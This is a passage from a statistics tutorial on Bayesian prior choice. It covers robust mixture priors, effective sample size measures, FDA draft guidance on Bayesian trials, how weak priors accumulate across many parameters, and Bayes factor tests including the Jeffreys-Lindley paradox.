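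The weak part of the prior can also be too weak. A flat prior on a response rate covers only the range from 0 to 1, but a prior on an unbounded quantity can be arbitrarily wide. Suppose individual patients' scores have a standard deviation of 10, the old record implies an average of 0 and counts as much as 100 patients, and 20 new patients average 10. The strong part again starts with 90% of the weight.

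| Standard deviation of the weak part | Strong part's weight afterwards | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (worth one patient) | 0.01 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 6.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 1.7 |

Making the weak part as vague as possible gives almost no protection. A prior that spreads its probability over millions of points assigns so little to the observed result that even a badly wrong strong prior predicts the data better. A weak part with as much information as one patient, known as a unit-information prior, avoids this. A later section uses the same prior to test whether an effect is zero.

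### Prior-data conflict and the tails of the prior

Some priors give way to conflicting data without any added component because of the shape of their tails. Suppose a reading of 10 has a standard error of 1, and the prior is centred at 0 with a scale of 1. Under a normal prior, readings should fall within about 3 of zero, so a reading of 10 is seven predictive standard deviations away. The posterior is still a single normal curve, centred at 5, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 6.4 that excludes both the prior's centre and the reading.

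A Cauchy prior with the same centre and scale gives about 9.8. The table compares the two for milder conflicts as well.

| Reading | Estimate, normal(0, 1) prior | Estimate, Cauchy(0, 1) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.8 |

The difference comes from the slopes of the two log densities. The estimate is roughly where the prior's pull towards zero balances the reading's pull towards itself. At a value θ, the normal prior's pull is θ, which grows without limit, while the Cauchy prior's pull is 2θ / (1 + θ²), which is strongest at θ = 1 and then fades. At 9.8 the Cauchy prior's pull is only 0.2, which equals the distance between the estimate and the reading.

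This behaviour follows from the heavy-tailed prior, which amounts to assuming that the old information may be irrelevant while the new data are sound. If the prior were normal and the measurement errors followed the Cauchy distribution, the same arithmetic would give an estimate of 0.2, and the analyst would in effect discard the reading. The heavy-tailed prior's assumption is usually right for a well-run trial with a borrowed placebo group, but it would be wrong for a faulty instrument.

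Weber and colleagues note that meta-analytic-predictive priors usually have heavy tails already, because the spread between trials is itself uncertain, and that these priors have almost no influence on the posterior when the conflict with the new data is strong enough. They recommend adding the weak part because it makes the prior lose influence faster. Their false-success figures show that with few new placebo patients, the heavy tails alone reduce the prior's influence too slowly.

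### Formal measures of effective sample size

A company that wants to replace placebo patients with a prior needs to know how many the prior replaces. The simple counts for normal and beta priors don't apply directly to mixture or heavy-tailed priors.

The formal measures use a quantity called information, which is how sharply a log density bends at a given point:

information = − d² log p(θ) / dθ²

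The log density of a normal prior with standard deviation ω has the same curvature everywhere, 1/ω² in absolute value. One reading with standard deviation σ contributes 1/σ², so the prior's effective sample size is the ratio of the two, σ²/ω². For other priors the curvature varies with the parameter value, and measures of effective sample size differ in where they evaluate it.

- The variance-ratio method ignores the bend and uses the width of the prior. It divides the variance of a single observation, averaged over the prior, by the prior's variance.
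- Morita, Thall and Müller (2008) measure the bend at the prior's mean. They start from a nearly uninformative prior with the same mean and find how many observations it would need before its posterior is expected to bend as sharply at that point.
- Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, divide the prior's information by that of one observation at every point, then average the ratio over the whole prior.

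All three give 100 for Beta(30, 70). The table shows their results for less convenient priors. The third row is a t distribution with three degrees of freedom; a normal prior with the same scale would be worth 100 observations. The fourth is the ankylosing spondylitis prior, approximated by a mixture of three beta distributions. The last is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, each worth 25 observations, centred at −2 and 2.

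| Prior | Variance ratio | Morita and colleagues | Neuenschwander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(30, 70) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% Beta(30, 70), 10% Beta(1, 1) | 15 | 95 | about 80 |
| t, three degrees of freedom | 33 | 133 | 67 |
| Placebo prior from eight trials | 26 | 91 | 38 |
| Two separate normal curves | 12.5 | 0 | 13.7 |

In the second row, the flat part makes up only a tenth of the prior but supplies most of its variance, so the variance ratio falls from 100 to 15. Morita and colleagues' method gives 95, because the flat part hardly changes the curvature at the mean. In the last row, the prior's mean falls in the valley between two peaks, where the curvature happens to be zero, so their method gives zero.

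A company could claim that its placebo prior replaces 26 placebo patients or 91, depending on the method. Morita and colleagues' figure also depends on the approximation to the prior. It is 26 with a single beta distribution, 57 with a mixture of two and 91 with a mixture of three, although Neuenschwander and colleagues found that the two mixtures fit about equally well.

Neuenschwander and colleagues propose a test called predictive consistency for choosing between the methods. If a prior is worth some number of patients and the trial adds N more, the posterior should be worth the sum of the two, on average over the data that the prior predicts. For the t prior, the variance ratio gives 33 patients before any data. After 100 observations it gives an average of 162 for the posterior, which implies that the prior was worth 62. Morita and colleagues' method gives 133 before any data and implies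 83 after 100 observations. After 1,000 observations, the variance ratio implies 67 and Morita and colleagues' method implies 70. Neuenschwander and colleagues' own measure gives 67 at every stage, and they prove that it always passes the test.

This is a good reason to prefer it when planning a trial, though the patient count still depends on the scale used. The flat prior Beta(1, 1) counts as zero patients on the probability scale and two on the log-odds scale. The method also covers only one unknown quantity at a time.

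It can also show how much a hierarchical model borrows inside a single trial. Neuenschwander and colleagues reanalysed a trial of the drug imatinib in ten subtypes of sarcoma, a group of cancers. One subtype had two patients, neither of whom responded. Under the full hierarchical model, the posterior for that subtype held as much information as data from 54 patients, nearly all of it borrowed from the other nine subtypes. With half the weight on a weak component, that fell to 18 patients.

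### Counts that depend on the data

A prior's effective sample size, averaged over the data the prior expects, can be misleading when the data are surprising. By Neuenschwander and colleagues' formula, the Cauchy(0, 1) prior is equivalent to half a reading. Adding half a reading of zero would pull a reading of 2 down to 1.33, close to the 1.28 that the Cauchy prior actually gives. It would pull a reading of 10 down to 6.7, but the Cauchy prior gives 9.8.

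Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2021), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, separate the information a prior contains from its effect on the analysis of the data at hand. To measure that effect, they imagine a researcher who starts from a weak baseline prior and has the same data plus some extra observations. The prior's effect is the number of extra observations that brings this researcher's posterior closest to the one produced by the original prior. Because the extra observations are hypothetical, the method simulates them many times from the current posterior and averages the results.

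One simulation combined 20 observations with a normal prior worth 10 observations by the simple count. By the new count, the prior was worth about 10.5 observations when the data agreed with it and about 14.5 in the data set that disagreed most. A prior that disagrees with the data shifts the estimate as well as reducing its uncertainty, and another researcher would need more observations to match both changes. A Beta(5, 5) prior is worth 8 observations when the simple count starts from a flat prior. With 20 trials, its new count ranged from about 7.5 when 10 trials succeeded to about 12 when 2 did.

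Under this definition, a wrong prior counts for more because it has more influence. *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* (Wang, Zhang and Yin, 2025) instead allows a wrong prior to have a negative count. The method uses the fact that, in a one-sided test, the p-value approximately equals the posterior probability of the null hypothesis under an uninformative prior. Adding an informative prior changes the strength of the evidence, as would changing the sample size. The prior's count is the change in sample size that would have the same effect on the test.

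For a normal prior worth m observations by the simple count, n real observations with a standard deviation of 1, and a true mean of zero, the result is

count = m × n × (1 − m × δ²) / (m + n)

where δ is the distance between the prior's centre and the truth. The count turns negative when m × δ² exceeds 1, which happens when the prior misses the truth by more than its own standard deviation. Wang and colleagues compared their method with that of Morita and colleagues and with an earlier one by Reimherr and colleagues, which asks how much the prior improves the accuracy of the estimate. Each simulation had 100 observations and a prior worth 30 by the simple count.

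| Method | Prior centred on the truth | Prior off by half a standard deviation of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Morita and colleagues | 30 | 30 |
| Reimherr and colleagues | 47 | −26 |
| Wang and colleagues | 23 | −174 |

The three figures in the last column describe the same prior. The first measures how sharp the prior is, without using the data. The second shows that it makes the estimate less accurate, and the third shows that it makes the test much more misleading.

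A measure based on test results can give higher scores to priors that exaggerate the difference between two groups, which is a problem in drug trials. Wang and colleagues simulated two groups with true response rates of 70% and 20%. Priors worth 10 patients each scored 9 when centred on those rates and 27 when centred on 90% and 10%. The second pair scored higher because exaggerating the difference makes the test more likely to find it. A regulator would want an exaggerating prior to score worse than an accurate one.

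### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA published its draft guidance on Bayesian trials on 12 January 2026. Comments had to arrive by 13 March for the agency to consider them before it began work on the final version (Federal Register, 2026). The guidance still appears to be a draft in early December 2026, and even a final version would only make recommendations. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, nevertheless reads the draft as a formal shift towards accepting Bayesian analysis as the main evidence in pivotal trials, provided companies justify their designs in detail.

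The FDA has accepted some borrowing. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections, after a main analysis that combined a large trial with data from an earlier, smaller one.

The draft's "minimally informative" priors are close to what this literature calls weakly informative. A company can base one on the plausible size of a change in the outcome and on the variability in earlier studies. The draft says that data usually overwhelm such priors. Citing Gelman's 2006 paper on the spread between groups, it warns that where the data provide little information about a quantity, a supposedly neutral prior can put weight on values known to be unlikely and have a large effect on the estimates. The draft also recommends that companies check what a prior on one scale implies on another.

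The draft cites both Morita's and Neuenschwander's methods for calculating effective sample size but doesn't choose between them. It asks companies to calculate effective sample size over the plausible range of outcomes and report the mean and maximum. The differences in the tables above suggest that a company should also name its method. The draft notes that a prior can count for more patients than it came from, because its effective sample size rises when the new measurements are noisier, as with the parcel's scale. For priors that react to the data, the draft recommends recalculating effective sample size after the trial.

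To prepare for conflict between the prior and the trial data, the draft advises companies to simulate a range of true effects before the trial, including no effect, and see how the analysis behaves when the prior is wrong. It gives children's trials as an example. If a company used its adult results as the prior at full strength, those results would often meet the criterion for success on their own, and the children's data could hardly change the conclusion. The draft suggests a prior centred on a similar benefit but with more uncertainty, and lists mixture priors among the ways to do this.

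Borrowing usually raises the false-positive rate above the standard 2.5%, and some statisticians have used the size of the increase to measure how much a trial borrows. The FDA's draft takes a less conventional position and recommends against this, because a company that borrows evidence of a benefit is assuming that the evidence is relevant, and judging the prior only by what happens when there is no benefit is inconsistent with that assumption. The argument is reasonable, but it depends entirely on the old evidence being relevant, and simulations with no effect are still the clearest way to see what happens when it isn't.

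## Many weak priors that add up to a strong one

An effective sample size describes one unknown quantity, but many models contain hundreds. Analysts usually give each unknown its own weak prior and check the priors one at a time. Together, those priors can unintentionally imply a strong prior on a total or a prediction.

### A hundred coefficients

In a logistic regression with 100 yes-or-no predictors, each coded −1 or +1, normal(0, 1) priors on the coefficients are individually mild. Each puts 95% of its probability between −2 and 2.

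The logit of the predicted probability is the sum of the 100 coefficients, each multiplied by −1 or +1. Changing a coefficient's sign doesn't change its variance, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the logit has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A logit beyond ±5 corresponds to a probability below 0.7% or above 99.3%. Because 5 is half a standard deviation, about 62% of predicted probabilities lie in those two ranges under the prior.

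| Predictors | Standard deviation of the score | Predictions below 0.7% or above 99.3% | Predictions between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | under 0.0001% | 97% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 11% | 51% |
| 30 | 5.5 | 36% | 31% |
| 100 | 10 | 62% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 87% | 6% |

With 100 predictors, the analyst has in effect assumed that the model can predict most people's answers almost with certainty. This is easy to miss when predictors are added one at a time, since the 101st raises the prior standard deviation of the linear predictor only from 10 to 10.05.

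Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) describe a related effect geometrically. A large set of independent unit-normal coefficients almost certainly lies near the surface of a sphere, because a sum of many squares varies little relative to its size. The paper gives the sphere's radius as 1, but for p coefficients it is √p, or 10 here. The sum of the 100 squared coefficients has a 95% chance of falling between 74 and 130, so the prior nearly fixes the root-mean-square coefficient, at between 0.86 and 1.14. If the true effects are all around 0.1, which is common enough in social science, the prior probability of coefficients that small is about 10^−80.

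Heavy tails make the accumulation worse. In a sum of independent terms, the scales of Cauchy distributions add directly, while for normal distributions only the variances add. Under the default Cauchy prior for logistic regression, a model with 100 evenly split yes-or-no inputs has 97% of its predicted probabilities near 0 or 1. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt warn against many heavy-tailed parameters in one model. They note that a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 gives a spread above 50 about 1.2% of the time. A model with 100 such spreads has a 72% chance of at least one above 50.

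### Fifty thousand categories

The same thing happens with counts. Suppose an analyst wants the probability of each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 and has a text of 10,000 words. The Dirichlet distribution, the many-category version of the beta prior, adds imaginary observations to each category. The flat version adds only one per word, but that makes 50,000 in total, so the prior outweighs the real text five to one.

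Suppose a 10,000-word text contains 2,000 different words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and "the" appears 500 times. A flat prior adds one count for every word in the vocabulary, which lowers the estimate for "the" from 5% to 501/60,000, or 0.8%. The 48,000 unseen words together get 80% of the probability, although only one in five words in the text was new when it appeared.

Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, give a more extreme example with 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys's prior adds half an observation to every category, 500 in all, so the two categories that hold all the data get a combined probability of 4/503, or 0.8%.

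They suggest adding 1/m to each of m categories, so the whole prior counts as one observation however many categories there are. The two observed categories then get estimated probabilities of about 50% and 25%, and the other 998 share the remaining 25%.

For the text, this remedy overcorrects. The table compares it with a hierarchical version, which Berger and colleagues also discuss, where the data determine how much to add per category. The last column gives the number of different words that each prior predicts for a text of 10,000 words. The actual number is 2,000.

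| Imaginary observations per word | Total | Estimate for "the" | Chance that the next word is new | Different words predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.8% | 80% | 8,300 |
| 1/50,000 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.01% | 10 |
| About 0.015, fitted to the text | 770 | 4.6% | 7% | 2,000 |

A prior worth one observation in total is weak for common words but very strong for rare ones, because it makes a text with more than a few dozen different words nearly impossible. Estimating the prior's total weight from the data avoids both errors, but only if there is enough data. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) argues that no automatic prior can work well with three observations and about 1,000 unknowns, and that some outside guidance seems unavoidable.

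### Flat priors on many averages

Flat priors add no imaginary observations, but using many of them together can also give misleading results. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a true deviation μ from the national average, measured once with a standard error of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior for each hospital is a normal curve centred on its reading x with a standard deviation of 1. This is fine for any one hospital, and 95% of the 95% posterior intervals built this way contain the true deviation.

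Now suppose that the analyst wants the sum of the squared deviations, as a measure of how much hospitals differ overall. For each hospital,

posterior mean of μ² = x² + 1

average value of x² over repeated measurements = μ² + 1

The measurement error counts twice because the readings scatter around the true values and the posterior scatters around the readings. For p hospitals, the posterior mean of the sum of squared deviations exceeds the true value by 2p on average. If there are 100 hospitals and every true deviation is 1, the true sum is 100, but the posterior is centred near 300, with a 95% interval from roughly 240 to 365. With more such hospitals, the interval narrows relative to the sum, but the posterior mean stays about three times the true value. Berger and colleagues trace this example to a 1959 paper by Charles Stein, and add that very wide normal priors give practically the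 same wrong answer.

The normal(0, 1) prior halves each reading, which helps only if the true deviations are about that size. The hierarchical model used earlier for schools and trials estimates the prior's width instead of fixing it at 1. The average squared reading is the average squared true deviation plus 1, so the analyst can subtract 1 to estimate the prior's variance. The table gives the posterior mean of the average squared deviation when there are many hospitals.

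| True average square | Flat prior | Normal(0, 1) prior | Normal prior, width estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.75 | about 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Having many unknowns is an advantage here. The spread between groups was very uncertain with eight schools, but we can estimate it well with a hundred hospitals.

### Seaman and colleagues' warning

Seaman, Seaman and Stamey (2012) pointed out in *Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors* that diffuse priors on parameters can imply a highly informative prior on a quantity computed from them, and that users often don't notice. One of their examples models the risk of coronary heart disease as a function of age, with normal priors of standard deviation 25 on the intercept and the slope.

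With only two coefficients, the prior on the risk is already extreme because age takes large values. At age 50, the score is the intercept plus 50 times the slope, and its prior standard deviation is about 1,250. The prior puts 99.7% of its probability on a heart disease risk below 0.7% or above 99.3% for a 50-year-old. It also puts 50% probability on the risk falling with age.

Kamary and Robert (2014), in *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors*, re-examined all four of the earlier paper's examples and concluded that its warnings were overstated. They blamed the heart disease result on an arbitrary prior with the wrong scale, and showed that better-scaled priors give stable answers. They tested this on 200 Swiss banknotes, some of them counterfeit, using the length of the note as the predictor. Maximum likelihood gives a slope of −1.09. A flat prior, Jeffreys's prior, and a prior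 scaled to the data and carrying as much information as one observation all give about −1.10.

But the kind of prior that Seaman and colleagues criticised did badly on the same notes. With a standard deviation of 25, the estimated slope was −0.09, a twelfth of the maximum likelihood value. A standard deviation of 100 gave −0.64, and only 900 brought the slope back to −1.11. A standard deviation of 25 is wide for a slope of about −1 but narrow for the intercept, which is the score of a note of length zero. Real notes are about 215 millimetres long, so a slope of −1.09 requires an intercept of about 233, more than nine standard deviations from the prior's centre. Measuring length from the average note would remove most of the problem. Stan's case study likewise warns that unit-scale priors are weak only if the parameters have appropriate units.

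In Kamary and Robert's other examples, how much the prior matters depends on which quantity the analyst cares about. In a set of four related regressions, two priors on the spread between them gave nearly identical slopes, but the estimates of the spread itself were about 0.4 and 2.3. For a measure of how evenly eight categories share the total, 50 observations gave estimates from 0.31 to 0.45 depending on the prior, and 10,000 gave 0.39 or 0.40 under all of them. Under the flat prior, average evenness is 0.83 for eight categories, on a scale where 1 is a perfectly even split, and 0.96 for 50,000 categories, with almost no variation around that average. Kamary and Robert are right that a decent amount of data removes the prior's effect when there are two coefficients or eight categories, but their examples don't include models in which the number of unknowns is close to the number of observations.

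### Judging a prior by the data it would produce

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt conclude that nobody can judge a prior without the likelihood. The same normal(0, 1) prior is mild in a model with one predictor and extreme in a model with 100. They test a prior by asking, "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?"

An analyst can answer it by simulation before looking at the outcomes:

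1. Draw a value for every unknown from its prior.
2. Use the model to calculate the predictions for the actual cases, with their actual predictors.
3. Generate imaginary outcomes from those predictions.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and compare the results with what is plausible in the field.

Whether the analyst notices the problem in step 4 depends on what they check. With the 100 predictors, about half of the simulated answers are yes, which looks sensible. The problem appears in the predicted probabilities, or in pairs of people with identical predictors. Under this prior, such pairs give the same answer 92% of the time, compared with 59% for a single predictor. An analyst who knows that people with the same predictors often vote differently would see that something is wrong.

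Simulation can reveal a bad prior but doesn't show how to fix it. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) shows that intuition about priors is poor even for a toxin experiment with two coefficients. As the prior on one coefficient widens, the predicted data concentrate on just two outcomes. For the intercept, the two outcomes are that every animal lives or every animal dies.

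*Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020) describes a method that works backward from the user's probabilities for observable outcomes to a prior that matches them. In its logistic regression experiment, the method recovered priors on two to six coefficients, far fewer than 100, and the task got harder with each added coefficient.

One objection is that a prior should describe what the analyst knew before the study, so it shouldn't depend on how the study measures things. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt reply that this holds for an ideal prior, but real priors are approximations, and the likelihood determines which flaws in the approximation matter. They don't extend this argument to setting the prior from the study's results. An analyst who gets an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, finds it reasonable and then centres the prior on 0.3 has overstated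 the evidence. The number of predictors and their coding are safer to use, because the analyst knows them before seeing any outcomes.

### Tighter priors for bigger models

The simplest fix is to narrow each prior as the model grows. If p coefficients each have a prior standard deviation of s / √p, where the analyst has to choose s, the score's standard deviation stays at s regardless of p.

Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, derive it from the predicted probability. If that probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its logit follows the logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Dividing this equally among the intercept and p standardised predictors gives each a normal prior with

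variance = π² / ( 3(p + 1) )

The standard deviation is 1.28 for one predictor, 0.91 for three and 0.18 for a hundred. With a hundred predictors, only 0.6% of predictions then start out in the two extremes, compared with 62% before.

Newman and colleagues simulated small data sets and compared this prior with normal priors of standard deviation 1,000. With one predictor and 15 observations, the average squared error of the slope fell from 1.09 to 0.20, and the 95% interval contained the true slope 93% of the time, up from 78%. With 100 observations, the two priors performed about the same. The design favored this prior, because a standard deviation of 1,000 is far too wide on the logit scale and the true slopes were small. The simulations also used at most three predictors, so they provide little evidence about how weak priors add up across many predictors.

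One drawback of equal division is that it narrows the intercept's prior along with all the others. With 100 predictors, that prior puts the probability for an average case between 41% and 59%, which is far too high for a rare disease. Newman and colleagues therefore also describe a version that gives the intercept its own centre and a fixed share of the variance, and divides the rest of the variance among the predictors.

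The second drawback is that tighter priors can shrink large effects too much. If the data alone would put one of the 100 coefficients at 1, with a standard error of 0.25, a normal(0, 1) prior reduces it to 0.94, but a normal(0, 0.18) prior reduces it to 0.34. The shrinkage was milder in Newman and colleagues' simulations. In the version with a separate intercept, with three predictors and 50 observations, the average estimate of the largest slope was −0.30, when the true value was −0.6. Applying the same tight prior to every coefficient therefore suits models with many small effects better than models with a few large ones.

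### A prior on how much the model explains

The alternative is to set a prior on the total and divide it among the coefficients. In linear regression, the natural total is R², the share of the outcome's variation that the predictors explain. Independent normal(0, 1) priors on the coefficients imply a high R². If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, the prior median of R² is 81% with five predictors and 97% with 30, which is more than most analysts would expect to explain.

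Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, tested a prior known as R2D2, which works backwards from R²:

1. Give R² a beta prior. Theirs was Beta(1, 2), with a mean of one third.
2. Convert R² to the total variance of the predictors' combined effect, which is the noise variance times R² / (1 − R²).
3. Divide that total among the coefficients in random shares that add up to one.
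4. Give each coefficient a normal prior whose variance is its share.

One predictor can now have a large effect by taking a large share, but this leaves less for the others. For logistic regression, Riha and colleagues use an approximate noise variance, which is 4 when yes and no outcomes are equally common.

They generated data sets of 100 observations in which all 30 predictors had real effects, then fitted models with 1 to 30 predictors. Predictions for new cases got worse as the model grew with normal(0, 1) priors, even though the larger models were closer to the truth, but not with the R² prior. The results were similar for logistic regression. In a further test, only 15 of 50 predictors mattered, and the software added predictors one at a time in order of apparent usefulness. Once the model had five or more predictors, predictions were always better with the R² prior.

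Riha and colleagues argue that when a large model predicts badly and dropping predictors helps, the cause may be that its priors together put too much probability on absurd predictions. Analysts tend to blame the model's size instead.

The experiments used simulated data, and the gap between the priors shrank when the true R² was high, because normal(0, 1) priors are then closer to the truth. The normal priors also kept a standard deviation of 1 at every model size. The experiments therefore show clearly that accumulating weak priors does harm, but they don't show how much better the R² prior performs than narrower normal priors would.

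The R² prior has its own accumulation problem. Riha and colleagues drew the shares from a flat Dirichlet distribution, the same prior that overwhelmed the 10,000 words. With very many predictors, this distribution makes a nearly even division of the total almost certain. It worked with 15 real effects among 50 predictors, but an analyst looking for three among 5,000 would need a prior that favours uneven shares.

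A shared total is also wrong for a coefficient that the analyst has separate information about. In a randomised trial, the analyst may know a lot about the drug's effect from earlier studies, and that knowledge doesn't change when the patients' age, weight and blood pressure are added to the model. Riha and colleagues found that making such a coefficient share the total with the others can worsen predictions, compared with giving it a separate prior.

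## Testing whether an effect is exactly zero

A drug company may want to know whether a drug has any effect before estimating how large the effect is. The continuous priors discussed so far can't be used to test this, because they give probability zero to any single value, including an effect of exactly zero. Jeffreys therefore assigned some prior probability to that value. The analyst then compares the null hypothesis that the effect is zero with the alternative that it has some other value, described by a prior. A very wide prior on the effect is usually harmless in estimation, but it can determine the result of this test.

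### Comparing two hypotheses by their predictions

The Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Bayes' theorem uses it to update the odds between the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

*Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) uses the example of five heads in five tosses. This result has a probability of 1/32 with a fair coin and 1 with a two-headed coin, so the Bayes factor is 32 to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin. Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a two-headed coin would still favour a fair coin by about 31 to 1. If the tosser has a slight bias towards heads, the run is only 1.17 times as likely as it is with a fair toss.

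If a hypothesis does not fix the parameter's value, the probability it gives the data is an average over the prior. Under a flat prior on the chance of heads, five heads in five tosses have a probability of 1/6, compared with 1/32 for a fair coin, so the Bayes factor is about 5.3 to 1 against a fair coin.

The p-value, the classical measure, is the probability of data at least as far from the null as those observed, if the null is true. A large p-value doesn't show that the null is right. A Bayes factor can support the null, and Kass and Raftery (1995) list this among its main advantages. For example, the Bayes factor for a fair coin against a flat prior on the probability of heads is 2.7 after five heads in ten tosses and 25 after 500 heads in 1,000.

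### The width of the prior in the normal case

Suppose a company measures the change in blood pressure in 100 patients who take its drug. Blood pressure falls by 1.96 points on average, and individual changes have a standard deviation σ of 10 points. The standard error is 1 point, so the average is z = 1.96 standard errors from zero and the p-value is 0.05.

Under the null, the average of n patients follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/n. Under the alternative, the true effect has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance gσ², so the average has variance gσ² + σ²/n. The number g is the prior variance relative to one observation's, so a prior worth k observations has g = 1/k. Dividing the two densities at the observed average gives the Bayes factor for the null:

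√(1 + ng) × exp( −(z²/2) × ng / (1 + ng) )

The table applies this formula to the 100 patients. The last column assumes that the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand.

| Prior standard deviation (points) | g | Estimated fall if there is an effect | Bayes factor for the null | Probability of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.57 | 0.48 | 32% |
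| 10 | 1 | 1.94 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.96 | 15 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.96 | 146 | 99% |
| Flat | infinite | 1.96 | infinite | 100% |

Once the prior's standard deviation exceeds 10 points, widening it further has almost no effect on the estimate, but the Bayes factor in favor of the null keeps growing in proportion to the width. Doubling the width of a wide prior halves its density at every effect near 1.96. In estimation, the analyst rescales the posterior to add up to one, which cancels the halving. The test has no such step, so the alternative gives the observed average half the probability it gave before. The probability under the null stays the same, so the Bayes factor doubles.

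More data don't remove this dependence. With any large number of patients, the Bayes factor favours the null about 100 times as strongly with g = 10,000 as with g = 1. If the effect is real, though, the exponential term eventually outweighs that factor of 100. If 1,000 patients had shown the same average fall, the data would favour an effect by about 7 million to 1 with g = 1 and by about 70,000 to 1 with g = 10,000.

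A flat prior suited the weight of the letter, but it makes this test useless because the result always favors the null. A flat prior still works for testing only whether the drug raises or lowers blood pressure. With a flat prior and no extra probability on zero, the chance that the drug raises blood pressure is 2.5%.

### The paradox of Lindley and Bartlett

In 1957 the statistician Dennis Lindley pointed out that a result can be significant at the 5% level while the null has a posterior probability of 95%. At a fixed z, the Bayes factor depends on n and g only through their product, so adding patients has the same effect as widening the prior. In the table, every result has a p-value of 0.05 and every prior has g = 1.

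| Patients | Average fall (points) | Bayes factor for the null | z at which the Bayes factor is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 15 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 146 | 3.7 |

With even prior odds, the null reaches 95% at about 17,000 patients.

The statistician M. S. Bartlett replied in the same year that Lindley had left the prior's width out of the formula. With the width restored, a flat prior over the whole line gives infinite support to the null, which Bartlett called a "silly answer". *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) shows that Jeffreys had made both points by 1935. Jeffreys wrote to Fisher in 1934 that seismologists kept a term in a formula if it exceeded some arbitrary multiple of its standard error, and that there ought to be a rule with an argument behind it, and the rule he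 found contains the √n.

Jeffreys explained the result as a comparison of coincidences. If the alternative makes the effect equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 1,000 points, the chance that it lies within one standard error (1 point) of zero is 2 in 1,000. An estimate that close to zero would therefore be surprising under the alternative but ordinary under the null. An estimate many standard errors from zero would be surprising under the null, but under the alternative it would be no more surprising than any other value.

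The statistician Jack Good gave a strong reason not to treat a p-value as the same amount of evidence at every sample size. His argument does not depend on Jeffreys's priors or any others. Suppose someone who doubts that a coin is fair names a rival value for the chance of heads, say 57%. If 51% of about 13,500 tosses are heads, the one-sided p-value is 1 in 100, yet 51% is far closer to 50% than to 57%. For any rival value, there is a sample size at which the same p-value supports the fair coin over that rival.

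Any single large study is unlikely to show the conflict. If the effect is zero, z exceeds 1.96 in one study in twenty. If the effect is real, z grows with √n and soon passes the threshold in the last column. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) likewise argues that a true Lindley paradox is unlikely in large samples.

### A prior worth one observation

A test therefore needs a proper prior with a specific width, even if the analyst has none in mind. In 1995 Kass and Wasserman proposed the unit-information prior, which carries as much information as one observation and has g = 1 in the normal case. For the blood pressure study, this prior has a standard deviation of 10 points and gives a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favor of the null.

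The same prior underlies the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 as a way to choose between models:

BIC = d × ln n − 2 × ln(maximum likelihood)

Here d is the number of parameters that the model estimates, and a lower BIC is better. Adding the drug's effect to a model with no effect costs ln n and improves the fit term by z². Half of the difference is

½ (ln n − z²) = ln( √n × exp(−z²/2) )

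This is the logarithm of the Bayes factor for g = 1, apart from terms that vanish as n grows. For the 100 patients, the BIC gives 1.46 and the exact formula gives 1.50.

*Approximate Bayes factors for unit root testing* (2021) summarises Kass and Wasserman's proof that, with a unit-information prior, the error in BIC's approximation to the log Bayes factor shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With other priors, the error generally does not shrink as n grows. An analyst who reads a difference in BIC as evidence is therefore in effect using a prior worth one observation, even though the BIC formula contains no prior.

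Aust and colleagues reduce the calculation to a rule of thumb. For p-values below 0.10, the Bayes factor for the null is roughly

3 × p × √n

With 100 observations, the p-value-based approximation gives a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favor of no effect when the p-value is 0.05. When the p-value is 0.005, it gives 0.15, or 6.7 to 1 for an effect. On 704 published t-tests, the approximation (with a Cauchy prior) stayed within a factor of three of the full Bayes factor except in very small samples. That is accurate enough by Jeffreys's standards. Aust and colleagues also find that the usual verbal labels for p-values, such as "strong" for 0.001 to 0.01, match the grades of evidence based on the Bayes factor only at around eight observations.

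### Several effects at once

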